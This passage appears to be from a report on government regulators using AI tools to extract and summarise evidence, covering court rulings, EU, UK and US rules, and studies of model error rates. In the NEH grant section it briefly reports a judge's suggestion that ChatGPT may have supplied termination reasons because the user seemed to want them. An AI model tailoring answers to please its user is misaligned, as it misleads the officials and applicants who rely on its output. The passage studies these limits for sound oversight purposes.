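*Morgan* allows competent subordinates to sift evidence. A language model could perhaps fill the same role, but the agency would have to show that the model was competent with this kind of document. A degree and ten years' service might be enough to show a physician's competence, but for a model the agency would need error rates from tests on similar dossiers.

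The uranium case is the most awkward for an agency that relies on AI summaries. Suppose Elsa's summary of the gout trial leaves out the nine patients with raised liver enzymes, and the director reads nothing else. If the law obliges the director to consider serious safety findings, a court following the Australian reasoning would find that the director had not done so. It would not matter whether software or a physician was responsible for the omission, or whether anyone could explain why the software made it.

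A tool that logs when a user opened each document could give a challenger better evidence of reading time than a photograph of a binder. After *McQueen*, though, a short reading time does not invalidate the decision if the summary was good. The less the official reads, the more the decision's validity depends on the summary's quality.

The *McQueen* ruling could apply to AI in two ways. It rests partly on an older English judgment, which treated the collective knowledge and expertise of civil servants as the minister's own. If the reviewer and the signatory both read only a machine's summary, nobody in the agency knows about the nine patients, so there is no collective knowledge of them to attribute to the signatory. On this reading, a machine-written summary is acceptable only if some official has read the source. Alternatively, the test could be whether the summary is accurate and complete,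 whoever or whatever wrote it. This second reading is closer to the wording of the judgment, but an agency would be taking a risk if it relied on it before a court had confirmed it.

In another Australian case, *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), a tax official entered details into a computer template, which produced a letter stating that a lump sum would clear a taxpayer's debt, including the interest. The tax office later asked for the interest. The Full Federal Court sided with the office by two to one, holding that there was no decision to waive the interest because no official had thought about it and reached a conclusion. If other courts followed this reasoning, a company with an approval letter might have no approval if no official had thought about whether to grant it.

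### The grants that ChatGPT sorted

In May 2026 a federal court in New York ruled in a case about officials who had used a chatbot to choose which grants to end. In April 2025 the National Endowment for the Humanities (NEH), which funds scholarship, had terminated more than 1,400 grants worth over $100 million. Judge Colleen McMahon reconstructed how this happened from emails, spreadsheets and sworn testimony (McMahon, 2026, in *American Council of Learned Societies v. National Endowment for the Humanities*).

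NEH staff began by rating grants awarded under President Biden as high, medium, low or "not applicable" for their links to diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) and other subjects that the new administration opposed. Then two employees of the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Justin Fox and Nate Cavanaugh, took over. Neither had previously worked in government or had experience awarding grants. To find reasons for ending grants that staff had rated "not applicable", Fox gave ChatGPT the short descriptions in the staff's spreadsheet and asked, "Does the following relate at all to DEI?" He asked for a yes or no and an explanation of under 120 characters. Fox did not define DEI and admitted he was unsure how ChatGPT understood it. Neither man read the grant applications.

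Asked whether projects related "at all" to DEI, ChatGPT answered yes for a study of China's persecution of the Uyghurs and for a history of how the plastics industry changed city building codes. McMahon suggested that ChatGPT may have supplied such reasons because the user seemed to want them. That is possible, but the evidence did not test it, and the phrase "at all" makes a yes more likely. ChatGPT sometimes answered no, as for a project on veterans in West Texas. DOGE marked a project on Chinese American veterans for termination.

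Michael McDonald, NEH's acting chairman, had legal authority over the grants. He received the lists without learning that ChatGPT had written many of the reasons on them. On 1 April he asked DOGE to spare projects whose stated reason showed no connection to DEI, but added that "it's your decision". Fox and Cavanaugh rejected his recommendation. DOGE staff wrote the termination letters, typed McDonald's name at the bottom and sent them from an address outside the agency. About 40 of the Biden-era grants survived.

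McDonald later testified that he had been "the final decider". McMahon did not believe him, partly because he could not explain why DOGE had kept some grants and ended others, and she called his name on the letters "a fig leaf". She held the terminations unlawful because they punished grantees for their viewpoints and discriminated by race, sex, religion and other protected characteristics, and because Congress had given DOGE no power over the grants.

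The ruling has limited bearing on ordinary regulatory review because the judge did not bar all use of chatbots to sort grants. The FDA has the legal power to approve drugs, and a reviewer who asks Elsa to summarise a trial is not looking for opinions to punish. If the director had read the physician's assessment and could explain the decision, a company would struggle to argue that the signature hid a lack of human judgment.

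Two parts of the ruling do carry over. The government argued that ChatGPT was responsible for any viewpoint discrimination, but McMahon answered that once officials adopt a machine's classifications, those classifications are the government's own. She also looked for signs that people had checked the classifications, and the government could not name a single grant that Fox had spared because he disagreed with ChatGPT's reason. That would prove little if nearly all of ChatGPT's answers were right, but many were so odd that even a brief check should have caught some.

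The case also concerned what evidence the government had to produce. It at first gave the court 27 documents as the record of its decision, none of which mentioned ChatGPT. The prompt and the spreadsheets became known only after McMahon ordered the government to produce everything the decision-makers had considered, directly or indirectly. That order added about 3,700 documents. A company challenging an FDA decision could argue on the same basis that the record should include reviewers' prompts to Elsa and its responses.

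The government appealed on 6 July 2026, and the case was still open in late August, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's history of the litigation, *Authors Guild v. National Endowment for the Humanities*. The ruling does not currently bind other trial courts. If the appeals court upholds it in an opinion that sets precedent, trial courts will have to follow that opinion only in New York, Connecticut and Vermont, the states the appeals court covers.

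### Europe's rules on AI and automated decisions

The EU's AI Act sets its strictest requirements for "high-risk" systems. Annex III lists many of these by use, such as deciding who qualifies for public benefits, assessing asylum claims or scoring people's creditworthiness. The list does not include approving medicines, authorising financial firms or granting environmental permits. A tool that summarises drug dossiers for assessors therefore probably falls outside the high-risk rules, even if patients depend on the result.

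For uses on the list, Article 6(3) exempts a system that poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. To qualify, the system must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work that a person has already finished, detect departures from earlier patterns of decisions without replacing the human assessment, or prepare for an assessment. A system that profiles people never qualifies. The Act's preamble gives indexing, searching and translating files as examples of preparation. Extraction looks much like these. A summary also prepares for an assessment, but if it leaves out the main reason to refuse, it has materially influenced the outcome. An agency seeking the exemption for a summarising tool would have to explain why that would not happen.

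Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, reject it and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation using the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the law firm Cooley's note *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for systems listed in Annex III now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator. The rules for high-risk AI built into products apply from 2 August 2028. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*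 says legislators delayed the duties partly so that companies would have the technical standards and guidelines first. Until the duties apply, Article 14 is a useful description of good oversight but is not binding.

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which already applies, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The article allows exceptions, with safeguards, for contracts, consent and decisions that other legislation authorises. Because of the word "solely", it seems that an organisation could avoid the rule by having a person approve whatever the machine produced.

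The EU's Court of Justice made that harder in December 2023. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculated scores for how likely people were to repay, and lenders used them. A woman who had been refused a loan asked how SCHUFA had scored her. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied a number and that the lender made the decision. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Had the court ruled otherwise, neither organisation would have had to explain the score, because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it and SCHUFA had not refused the loan.

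A regulator's AI tool could be in a similar position if the signatory nearly always follows its output. The tool would in effect have already made the decision, and a signature would not change that. The analogy is reasonable for a risk score that ranks people but weaker for a summary, which may contain no recommendation. The court has not extended the ruling to summaries.

### The British test and the American memorandum

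The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote the UK's version of Article 22. Since February 2026, a decision has counted as solely automated if it involved "no meaningful human involvement". The Act does not fully define the phrase, but organisations must consider how far a decision rests on profiling, and ministers may add detail by regulation. In its guidance on AI, the UK's data protection regulator says reviewers should have the authority and competence to go against the system's recommendation. They should also weigh the recommendation against other information and not apply it routinely.

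A supervisor who approves forty machine recommendations in a morning would have trouble meeting that standard, though this would depend largely on how simple the cases were. Failing to meet the standard no longer makes most such decisions unlawful, but the organisation must then tell the person about the decision and let them comment on it, ask for human intervention and contest it. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data, such as health records.

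The main guidance on AI for US federal agencies is M-25-21, a memorandum the White House's budget office issued in April 2025. Under it, AI is "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for a decision with legal, material, binding or significant effects in certain areas, which include human health and safety. Adding a human check does not by itself take a system out of this category. Agencies have to test high-impact systems before use, assess their effects, monitor them, train the staff who operate them and arrange suitable human oversight. The memorandum gave agencies a year to comply or stop using any system that fell short, although they can grant waivers.

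The memorandum covers drug review more easily than the European rules do, because it applies according to a decision's effects and does not depend on a list of uses that omits medicines. Whether it applies depends largely on whether the AI's output is a "principal basis" for the decision. The FDA could say that a summary of adverse events is only one of many things its director considers. That would be true if the physician had also worked from the data, but much less convincing if the physician had shortened Elsa's summary and the director had read the result. The agency makes this judgement about its own tools. An applicant who disagrees can complain, but ordinarily cannot sue to enforce the memorandum, because it is an instruction from the budget office to agencies.

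### What a company can rely on

The GDPR and its British counterpart protect only living people, so the maker of the gout tablet has no rights under Article 22, even if an assessor let a language model write the whole report. The patients in its trials have data protection rights, but the agency's decision is about the tablet, not about them. In financial regulation, the FCA authorises firms but also approves senior managers by name. A manager it turned down based on an automated score could use the British rules, though the manager's employer could not.

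Companies must rely on general administrative law, which has no special test for AI. In the United States, a court can set aside an agency's action as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important part of the problem or failed to examine the relevant data and explain its decision. In the EU, courts ask whether the opinion of EMA's expert committee shows a comprehensible link between the medical findings and the conclusion, a test from a 2002 case about slimming drugs. EU institutions must also examine all the relevant aspects of a case carefully and impartially. In 1991 the Technical University of Munich won a dispute over import duty on an electron microscope partly because the experts advising the European Commission lacked the necessary technical knowledge. An applicant might argue by analogy that an agency had relied on a tool nobody had shown to be fit for the task.

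German law has a more direct rule, which protects companies as well as people. Under section 35a of the Administrative Procedure Act, an authority may fully automate a formal decision only if legislation allows it and the decision involves no discretion or margin of judgement. This would rule out an automated decision on whether a drug's benefits outweigh its risks, but it does not apply to a decision that an official signs after reading a machine's summary.

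A company may never learn that AI played a part in a decision. European assessors need only "consider" disclosing it, and American courts are reluctant to question officials about how they reached a decision. But the company can often challenge a mistake without knowing whether a person or an AI made it. For example, if the number of patients who stopped taking the tablet is 41 in the refusal letter and 14 in the trial report, the company can cite the page of the trial report.

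Mistakes in the company's favour are much less likely to reach a court. If a summary leaves out the nine liver cases and the FDA approves the tablet, the company has no reason to complain, and patients have no way of knowing. Outsiders who do object may have no right to sue. In 2024 the US Supreme Court rejected doctors' challenge to the FDA's decisions on the abortion drug mifepristone without considering whether the agency had been right, because the doctors neither prescribed nor used the drug and could not show that the decisions had injured them.

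## Extracting data from a submission with AI

When a mistake favours the company, nobody outside the agency is likely to complain, so the agency has to find it. This is easiest with extraction, because a reviewer can check each value against the page it came from. The agency can also have people extract a sample of the same values and measure how often the AI is wrong. People who copy numbers for hours make many mistakes too, so AI can be an improvement without being perfect. Extraction is therefore the strongest case for AI assistance, provided the reviewer has decided beforehand what counts as the right value.

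### Writing the form

The reviewer starts by defining each field and the values it may hold. "Patients who stopped early" is ambiguous, because a patient can stop taking the tablet and still come to every visit. A better definition is "number of randomised patients who stopped taking the assigned tablet before week 26, for any reason", and the value must be a whole number from zero to the number randomised. For a trial result, the definition also needs to name the unit, the time of measurement, the trial arm (tablet or placebo) and the analysis population (the patients included in the calculation).

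A vague definition can cause the same mistake in report after report. *From archive to resource* (2026) describes a project at the drug company Roche to extract ten fields from 202 old reports of animal studies. The model did well on fields such as the name of the test facility, which usually appears on the cover page. But when a report listed several drugs without giving their purpose, the model confused anaesthetics with the agents used to kill the animals. It also had trouble when a report gave the animals' geographic origin but not their supplier.

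A pilot on a few documents can expose such problems early. In *Evaluating a Large Language Model for Semi-Automated Versus Human-Only Data Extraction* (2026), the protocol for a study of 100 trials, the whole team first extracts data from ten other trials by hand, compares answers, and revises the definitions and the AI's instructions. The team then freezes the instructions, because adjusting them during the test would overstate how well the tool works on new documents. The form has 70 fields, 26 of which depend on another field. If the model picks the wrong main outcome, for example, it will probably copy the wrong result and time point too, so it makes sense to check the main outcome first.

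The form should require a page or table number for every value, and preferably the exact words from the submission. The tool in *Hallucination vs interpretation* (Long, Boscardin and colleagues, 2025) had to find relevant quotations, explain how they answered the question and only then give the answer. If the model has invented a value, the quotation may not contain it, or may not appear in the document at all. An ordinary program can check for both problems. *Scope3Trace*, a system that Zheng, Duan and colleagues (2026) built to extract greenhouse-gas figures from company reports, checks every value against the source text in this way. However, a genuine quotation can come from the wrong row of a table, so the reviewer also needs to see the text around it.

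The model also needs to be able to answer "not reported". Otherwise it may fill an empty field with a plausible number from elsewhere in the dossier. The form should keep this answer separate from zero, because a report stating that nobody died of liver failure is different from one that doesn't mention deaths.

Models decline to answer too rarely. In *An ambiguity taxonomy for evaluating large language model performance on clinical registry abstraction*, Matheson, Castillo and colleagues (2026) had two Claude models answer questions about heart patients from hospital records, and told them to decline when they were not confident. The models declined only 43 times in 4,214. On the hardest questions, which were about when something happened, they declined 4.9% of the time, although their average accuracy was 62%.

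### Running the model and checking its output

Having the model copy the values first and leaving any calculation for later is safer. *TimeTox* (2026) tested a tool that works out from a trial's plan how many days the treatment will take up for a patient. On 20 artificial schedules, a model that read and calculated in one pass got the exact answer in 0.3% of 240 comparisons and came within three days in 41.5%. When the tool extracted the schedule first and then calculated from it, every answer was within three days. Unit conversion should also be a separate step. The model can copy the number and unit as printed, and an ordinary program can convert them by fixed rules, as *Scope3Trace* does.

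Running the model several times helps to find badly defined fields. Long and colleagues found that the AI's answers varied mostly on the questions where it also disagreed with people. Agreement is weaker evidence that an answer is right. *What is the value of large language models for improving extraction* compared three models on decisions by a French commission that assesses whether medicines are worth their cost. The models agreed completely on simple fields such as the type of treatment, but only 31% of all fields closely matched an expert's answers. Letting models discuss their differences can make their answers worse. Zheng and colleagues found that in free-form conversation, AI agents repeatedly replaced correct values with wrong ones.

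Once the model has filled in the form, programs can do some of the checking, but several errors are visible only in the source:

| Error | How it shows | What finds it |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong unit | The value is off by a constant factor, such as a uric acid level of 357 (micromoles per litre) where the form expects 6 (milligrams per decilitre) | A program that knows the plausible range |
| Wrong trial arm | Often no sign, since 18 of 300 dropouts is as plausible as 41 of 300 | The column heading in the source |
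| Wrong analysis population | Sometimes the total, such as 259 patients in a group of 300 | A program that compares totals, then the row label in the source |
| Missing value filled in | No quotation, or one that lacks the number | A search for the quoted words |
| Value left out | "Not reported" in a field that most reports cover | A search of the likely sections, or a second extraction |
| Misread scan | A changed digit or lost decimal point, so that totals may not add up | Arithmetic, then the image of the page |

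### An error that a format check misses

Suppose the main question in the gout trial is how many patients had a uric acid level below 6 milligrams per decilitre after six months. Page 212 of the trial report gives three analyses:

| Patients below 6 mg/dL at six months | Tablet | Placebo |
|---|---|---|
| Counting everyone who stopped early as a failure | 150 of 300 (50.0%) | 54 of 300 (18.0%) |
| Using the last measurement from those who stopped early | 174 of 300 (58.0%) | 60 of 300 (20.0%) |
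| Including only those who completed treatment | 150 of 259 (57.9%) | 54 of 282 (19.1%) |

The trial's plan names the first as the main analysis. The model returns this row:

| Field | Tablet | Placebo | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main result, patients below 6 mg/dL at six months | 174 of 300 (58.0%) | 60 of 300 (20.0%) | Page 212 |

A format check finds nothing wrong. The counts are whole numbers, the percentages are correct, the totals match the number of patients randomised, and all the figures are on page 212. But they come from the second analysis, which counts 24 people who had stopped taking the tablet as successes. The tablet's advantage over placebo therefore appears to be 38 percentage points rather than the 32 in the main analysis. A physician who opens the page and knows the trial's plan will see the mistake from the row label. If the model had used the third analysis, a program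 could have caught the mistake, because the total of 259 patients would not match the 300 randomised. Researchers have used emissions reports to test whether people look closely enough in practice.

When correcting the row, the physician should also log the old and new values, the page, the type of error and the model version. If reviewers simply type over mistakes, the agency never learns how often the tool is wrong, and the same vague definition keeps causing errors in the next dossier. The log should also show which values someone checked and left unchanged, since a value may be unchanged only because nobody checked it. The 2026 protocol has a useful severity scale. An inconsequential error most likely doesn't affect interpretation of the data, a minor one may, and a major one would lead to inaccurate conclusions if left uncorrected. Recording an advantage of 38 points when the true figure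 is 32 could well be a major error.

### How accurate AI and people are

The best evidence on extracting data with AI comes from systematic reviews, in which researchers gather all the studies on a question and extract the same facts from each. Their extraction forms resemble a regulator's, but they usually work from published articles, which are much shorter than a company's trial reports.

Gartlehner, Kugley and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence-assisted data extraction with a large language model*, compared two methods within six ongoing reviews. In one, versions of Claude extracted the data and a person verified it, while in the other, people did everything. Adjudicators assessed 9,341 items from 63 studies without knowing which method had produced each answer. The error rate was 9.0% for the AI-assisted method and 11.0% for the human-only method. Major errors were about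 equally common, at 2.5% and 2.7%.

On this evidence, AI makes extraction faster without making it less accurate. It saved a median of 41 minutes per study, though the researchers struggled to track time consistently. For a drug with five trials, that would be about three and a half hours in a ten-month review. The saving might be larger with long trial reports, but checking them would also take longer.

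AI-assisted and human-only extraction gave the same answer for only 77.2% of the items. Some of the differences were probably harmless, but the figure suggests that the two teams often made different mistakes. An agency could therefore have a person extract the most important fields without seeing the AI's answers, then compare the two sets.

Under both methods, the most common error was a missed item. *What Level of Automation is "Good Enough"?* (2025) also found that the values its models extracted from trial reports were mostly right, but that the models left out key information. With customised instructions, the models found up to 15% more of it. A tool that rarely invents values could still miss a lot of information, so claims about hallucination call for caution. Elicit, for example, which sells a tool for systematic reviews, puts its hallucination rate at 1.0% over 5,100 data points,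 the same as experienced human reviewers.

Estimates of human error vary widely, partly because researchers count errors differently. In *Effects of double data extraction on errors in evidence synthesis*, Tang, Wang and colleagues asked 100 people to extract side-effect counts from published trials. Measured by study, the error rate was about 65% for drug trials and 60% for trials of other treatments, and still about 45% and 40% after a second person's cross-check. *Who Fails Where?* (2026) found that a research assistant filled in 98.4% of fields correctly from 49 ultrasound reports, better than any of the three AI models it tested. But each report had 185 fields, so the assistant made about three mistakes per report. The assistant would also have a high error rate if one wrong field made a whole report count as wrong. An agency comparing AI with its staff has to count errors the same way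 for both.

People and AI also make different kinds of mistake. Long and colleagues compared AI answers with those in a published review of 187 papers and found inaccuracies in 1.51% of the AI's answers and 4.37% of the human ones. The AI's inaccuracies were omissions and wrong categories, while people sometimes recorded facts that weren't in the paper. The comparison may favour the AI, because the researchers had refined its instructions on the same papers until its agreement with people stopped improving. They also looked for errors only where the AI and human answers differed, so they would have missed any mistake both had made.

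Other results are less encouraging. In *Evaluating AI Performance in Systematic Literature Reviews for HEOR*, a case study in health economics, an average of 73% of the AI's extractions were correct, 13% were wrong, 5% were incomplete and 8% were missing. Costs were the worst, with 25% wrong. *Human versus artificial intelligence for data extraction in systematic literature reviews*, which covers studies published since January 2025, reports accuracy of 37.0% to 66.7% for regulatory and clinical trial tasks, but concludes that AI's overall accuracy is comparable to that of human extraction.

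Regulators' own documents can also be easy to extract from if the fields are simple. *Large language model-based extraction and analysis of public assessment reports* used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, on 3,717 reports from European, Japanese, Swiss and Australian regulators. For drug class, it achieved an F1 score of 0.96. This score combines precision, P, the share of extracted values that are right, with recall, R, the share of the values in the documents that the model found:

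F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

A model that extracts drug class accurately may not do as well on dropouts or liver enzymes. Many of the models in these studies are also old, and newer ones may well do better. An agency therefore needs to test its current model on its own dossiers, field by field.

In *Comparing the accuracy of AI-assisted data extraction versus human double extraction*, Peng, Fan and colleagues (2025) set out a randomised trial that tests staffing more directly, by comparing one person using AI with two people working without it. They planned to publish the results in 2026. The evidence on individual users is thin so far. *A foundation model for human-AI collaboration in medical literature mining* reports a pilot with two medical researchers in which AI raised accuracy from 80% to 85% and cut the average time per task from 114 seconds to 83.

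### Checking 80,000 funding applications

One of the largest tests in government comes from Portugal, which offered to reimburse households for energy-saving work such as new windows and solar panels. It received about 80,000 applications, averaging eleven documents each. Marques, Duarte and colleagues (2025) describe the system in *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications*. GPT-4o extracted details such as the invoice amount and the buyer's name, and returned "None" if a value was missing. The system then compared these details with the application. It marked matches "No Verification Needed" and sent mismatches to a reviewer.

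The researchers tested about 7,000 fields from 200 applications. They found that 88% of outputs were accurate and that, on average, 76% of fields needed no human intervention. Some accurate outputs presumably still needed a person, since someone has to resolve a mismatch even when the system was right to flag it. The 76% also includes fields where the system made an error that a reviewer could see immediately, such as a misplaced digit. Counting these as needing no intervention may be reasonable when the two values appear side by side, but in a drug review, a physician who sees 14 dropouts has no reason to suspect that the dossier says 41.

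The study separates four types of error:

- Minor errors are slips that a reviewer can recognise and correct at once, such as a misspelt name. The researchers also put some false alerts here.
- Reading errors occur when the model cannot read or process a file properly.
- False alarms occur when the system flags a problem that does not exist. They cost the reviewer time.
- Missed errors occur when the system fails to detect a real problem. The paper calls these "false positives", although many readers would expect the opposite term.

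Missed errors are the most dangerous, because the label "No Verification Needed" gives the reviewer a reason not to look. The researchers describe them as rare, but the whole programme had about 2.8 million fields, at about 35 per application, so even one missed error per thousand fields would leave 2,800 undetected. When choosing a model, the team prioritised avoiding false alarms, which create extra work. This may be sensible for window subsidies, but a medicines regulator should usually accept more false alarms to miss fewer real problems.

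Reviewers' productivity rose by 20.1% after the system was introduced, and the share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%. These before-and-after comparisons had no control group, and reviewers may have been improving with practice anyway. The system cost about nine cents and took about 90 seconds per application. Reviewers still had to handle roughly 10% of documents themselves because the system did not support their formats.

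### Where extraction becomes interpretation

GPT-4o did less well in a second Portuguese programme, for companies that wanted to expand abroad, where it had to decide which of a company's planned activities were eligible and whether each was "marketing" or "organisational". Marques and colleagues tested it on 764 past applications and found that it agreed with reviewers only about 70% of the time. It agreed more often with the applicants. This should worry any regulator that gets most of its information from the company it is judging.

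In the hospital study, accuracy also fell as the questions required more reasoning. Matheson and colleagues had experienced staff sort the questions by difficulty before seeing any AI output. The models averaged 96% on simple questions, such as whether a patient had received a drug, but got the patient's arrival time right only 20% of the time and the reason for the procedure 12%. Finding the arrival time can require judgement, because the ambulance notes, the nurse's notes and the bill may each give a different one. The study covered only 25 patients in its main phase, and all four authors work for or advise the company that conducted it.

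An overall average can hide such failures. The models got 89.6% of all answers right, but only 84.0% when each question counted equally, because the easy questions came up more often. A regulator that looked only at the overall average might trust the tool with fields where it is usually wrong.

A difficult question can still have one right answer. Two specialists from the company that ran the hospital study answered each question independently and agreed about 98% of the time, although the researchers didn't measure agreement separately for the hardest questions. A rule about which document takes precedence might therefore help the model. But some questions have more than one reasonable answer. Long and colleagues found that in about 10% of cases, the AI and human answers differed but were both complete and justifiable. People disagreed with each other on the same kinds of question, such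 as a study's reason for using AI.

Suppose a patient in a gout trial complains of nausea, misses a visit and then withdraws consent. The trial report lists "withdrew consent" as the reason for stopping, but the case history suggests that the tablet made the patient ill. Copying the listed reason is extraction, while deciding that nausea was the real reason is appraisal. The form can have a field for each. The model copies the listed reason and its page number into one, and the physician reads the case history before filling in the other.

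## Summarising evidence with AI

A reviewer can check an extracted value by opening one page. A single sentence in a summary may draw on forty pages, and there is no one correct sentence to compare it with. Checking every sentence isn't enough either, because a summary made up of true sentences can still mislead if it leaves something out, puts the wrong thing first or drops a "may".

### Four kinds of error

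Suppose the report of the gout trial contains this passage:

> Nine of the 300 patients on the tablet and one of the 300 on placebo stopped treatment because their liver enzymes had risen. The tablet may have caused the rise. Levels returned to normal in six of the nine, and the other three did not come back for testing. The trial excluded people with liver disease.

A model could get this wrong in four ways:

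| Error | Sentence in the summary | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Invented content | "An earlier Japanese trial found no effect on the liver." | The dossier contains no such trial |
| Distorted content | "The tablet caused liver enzymes to rise in nine patients." | The report has "may have caused" |
| Overgeneralisation | "Rises in liver enzymes on the tablet are reversible." | This is known for six patients, none of whom had liver disease |
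| Omission | "Liver enzymes returned to normal in six patients who stopped the tablet." | Every word is true, but three patients are missing |

The term "hallucination" covers invention, distortion and overgeneralisation but not omission, so a tool could have a hallucination rate of zero and still leave out three patients who were never retested. A summary can also mislead through emphasis. If it puts a liver finding after three paragraphs on nausea, a busy director may never reach it.

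### Claims that grow broader

Language models have overgeneralised even when summarising short texts. In *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, Peters and Chin-Yee (2025) compared 4,900 AI summaries with their sources, which were 200 abstracts from leading journals and 100 full medical articles. The ten models tested were GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o, ChatGPT-4.5, LLaMA 2 70B, LLaMA 3.3 70B, Claude 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek.

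The researchers looked for three kinds of broad conclusion: an unquantified claim about a whole category of people or things, a result stated in the present tense, and a recommendation. For example, one trial found that the diabetes drug dulaglutide controlled young patients' blood sugar better than placebo over 26 weeks. LLaMA 3.3's summary described the drug as "an effective and safe treatment option", although the original conclusion did not mention safety.

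Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion. When the researchers asked only for a summary, broad conclusions appeared in 89 of LLaMA 3.3's summaries, 65 of ChatGPT-4o's and 46 of DeepSeek's. Across all the prompts, these three models' summaries contained broad conclusions more often than the abstracts did, by 26 to 73 percentage points. The Claude models produced the fewest, with 19 for Claude 2, 31 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 40 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and did not differ significantly from the abstracts in the main analysis.

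Telling the models not to introduce inaccuracies backfired, roughly doubling the overall odds of a broad conclusion. DeepSeek's count of broad conclusions rose from 46 to 87, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's fell from 31 to 24.

Experts had already summarised the study's 100 full articles for NEJM Journal Watch, a service for doctors, and their summaries were not significantly broader than the articles. The odds of a broad conclusion were nearly five times as high in summaries by GPT-4 Turbo, ChatGPT-4o and DeepSeek as in the experts' summaries. The comparison included no Claude models.

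These figures probably overstate the number of errors that would matter to a regulator. The researchers counted a change from "was associated" to "is associated" the same as an added claim that a drug is safe, and they did not judge whether the evidence justified the broader wording. Still, unquantified claims are risky in an assessment with varied readers because, according to *Generics in science communication* (2026), scientists, lay people and language models interpret them differently. For example, a patient group may understand "the tablet is well tolerated" differently from the physician who wrote it.

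### From "may" to "is"

All ten of those models are now old, but newer ones still change how certain a claim sounds. Belem, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From 'May' to 'Is'*, measured this in rewritten text. If c(x) is the certainty that a text x expresses, on a scale from 0 to 1, the change between an original text o and a rewritten version m is

δ = c(m) − c(o)

The distortion rate is the share of texts for which δ is not zero. The researchers could not measure c directly from the text, so they had GPT-5.4 mini compare the two versions, without telling it which was the original, and pick the more certain one. Its choices matched the average human view better than a typical person's did, although people often disagreed with each other.

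When five models paraphrased single sentences about scientific findings, they changed the certainty of 37.5% to 64% of the sentences. All five did so more often when rewriting the findings as news, and using larger models did not solve the problem. Claude Opus 4.7 changed the certainty in 56% of news rewrites, Gemini 3.5 Flash in 70% and GPT-5.4 in 46%. Most models strengthened claims more often than they weakened them. GPT-5.4 weakened claims more often, including in about two-thirds of its changes in the news task.

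A regulator's work is closer to the study's medical task, which was to paraphrase sentences from radiology reports. The same three larger models changed the certainty of 19% to 27% of those sentences. In an early test on whole documents, smaller models altered 15% to 25% of the claims in academic abstracts but 2% to 5% of the sentences in radiology reports. Belem and colleagues have not yet fully validated the whole-document method against human judgement.

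When Claude Haiku 4.5 paraphrased the radiology sentences repeatedly, it had raised the certainty of 20% of them after one paraphrase and 40% after five. A drug review can involve a similar chain, in which a company summarises its trial, a model summarises the company's summary, the physician shortens the result and the director puts a sentence from it into the memorandum. People would catch some of the changes, but only if they went back to the trial report.

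When the researchers told the models to preserve the meaning, invent nothing and keep the original certainty, distortion in scientific paraphrases fell from 51% to 40%, and claims became weaker about as often as stronger. Peters and Chin-Yee recommended setting temperature, which controls randomness, to zero because that reduced overgeneralisation, but Belem and colleagues found that a zero setting increased changes in certainty. An agency would have to test the setting on its own documents.

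Du, Lu and Qu (2026), in *Possible or Definite?*, found larger losses. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and gpt-oss-120b on 1,200 clinical documents containing phrases such as "possible pneumonia". When asked to summarise a document for the next clinician, the models kept 50% to 55% of the labelled findings. They preserved the original level of certainty for fewer than half of these and turned about two in five into definite statements. Telling the models to preserve uncertain statements raised the share preserved to between 56% and 63%.

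Summaries are meant to leave some findings out, so a missing finding was not necessarily a mistake. The labels were also imperfect. They came from a rule-based program, and people who checked a sample judged 82% of them correct. In a separate test, Gemini 2.5 Flash classified the certainty of a finding correctly 78% of the time when asked directly. It could usually recognise when a finding was only "possible" but often left that out when summarising, so reviewers have good reason to ask about uncertainty separately.

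Models can also pass on exaggeration from the source. *Caught in the Web of Words* (2025) tested abstracts with "spin", wording that makes a treatment look better than its results justify. The models rated treatments as more beneficial when the abstract contained spin, and the 22 models that wrote simplified versions tended to keep it. A reviewer should therefore have the model summarise the trial reports rather than the company's summaries in Module 2 of the dossier.

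### What models invent and what they leave out

How often a model invents content seems to depend heavily on the request. In *Faithful by Design* (2026), one annotator scored 51 clinical trial summaries that three models had written for different audiences. Of the six aspects scored, the summaries did worst on unsupported claims, then on factual accuracy. Selective reporting was a less severe problem. *Artificial intelligence can match domain experts in evidence extraction and critical appraisal* found the opposite pattern when models answered set questions with explicit criteria about papers on microbes and cancer. The models rarely invented anything, and omissions were more common. One annotator is thin evidence, and the two studies differ in more than their prompts, but a request to summarise plausibly leaves a model more room to add things than a specific question does.

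A model that answers without source documents has even more room for error. *Accuracy Is Not Enough* reports that GPT-5 outscored senior trainees on an orthopaedic exam, but a third of its references were fabricated or misrepresented. This happened with both correct and wrong answers, so a reviewer cannot infer from a correct answer that the cited study exists.

*Evaluating large language models for evidence-based clinical question answering* found that GPT-5 often overstated the strength of evidence and occasionally confused evidence of no benefit with a lack of evidence. Confusing evidence of no harm with a lack of evidence could be dangerous. If none of the 300 patients in a trial develops liver failure, a statistical rule of thumb suggests that the true rate could still plausibly be as high as about 3/300, or 1%. It would be accurate to write that the trial found no liver failure, but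 concluding that the drug does not cause it could be badly wrong, and a million people may go on to take the drug.

### The Australian trial of 2024

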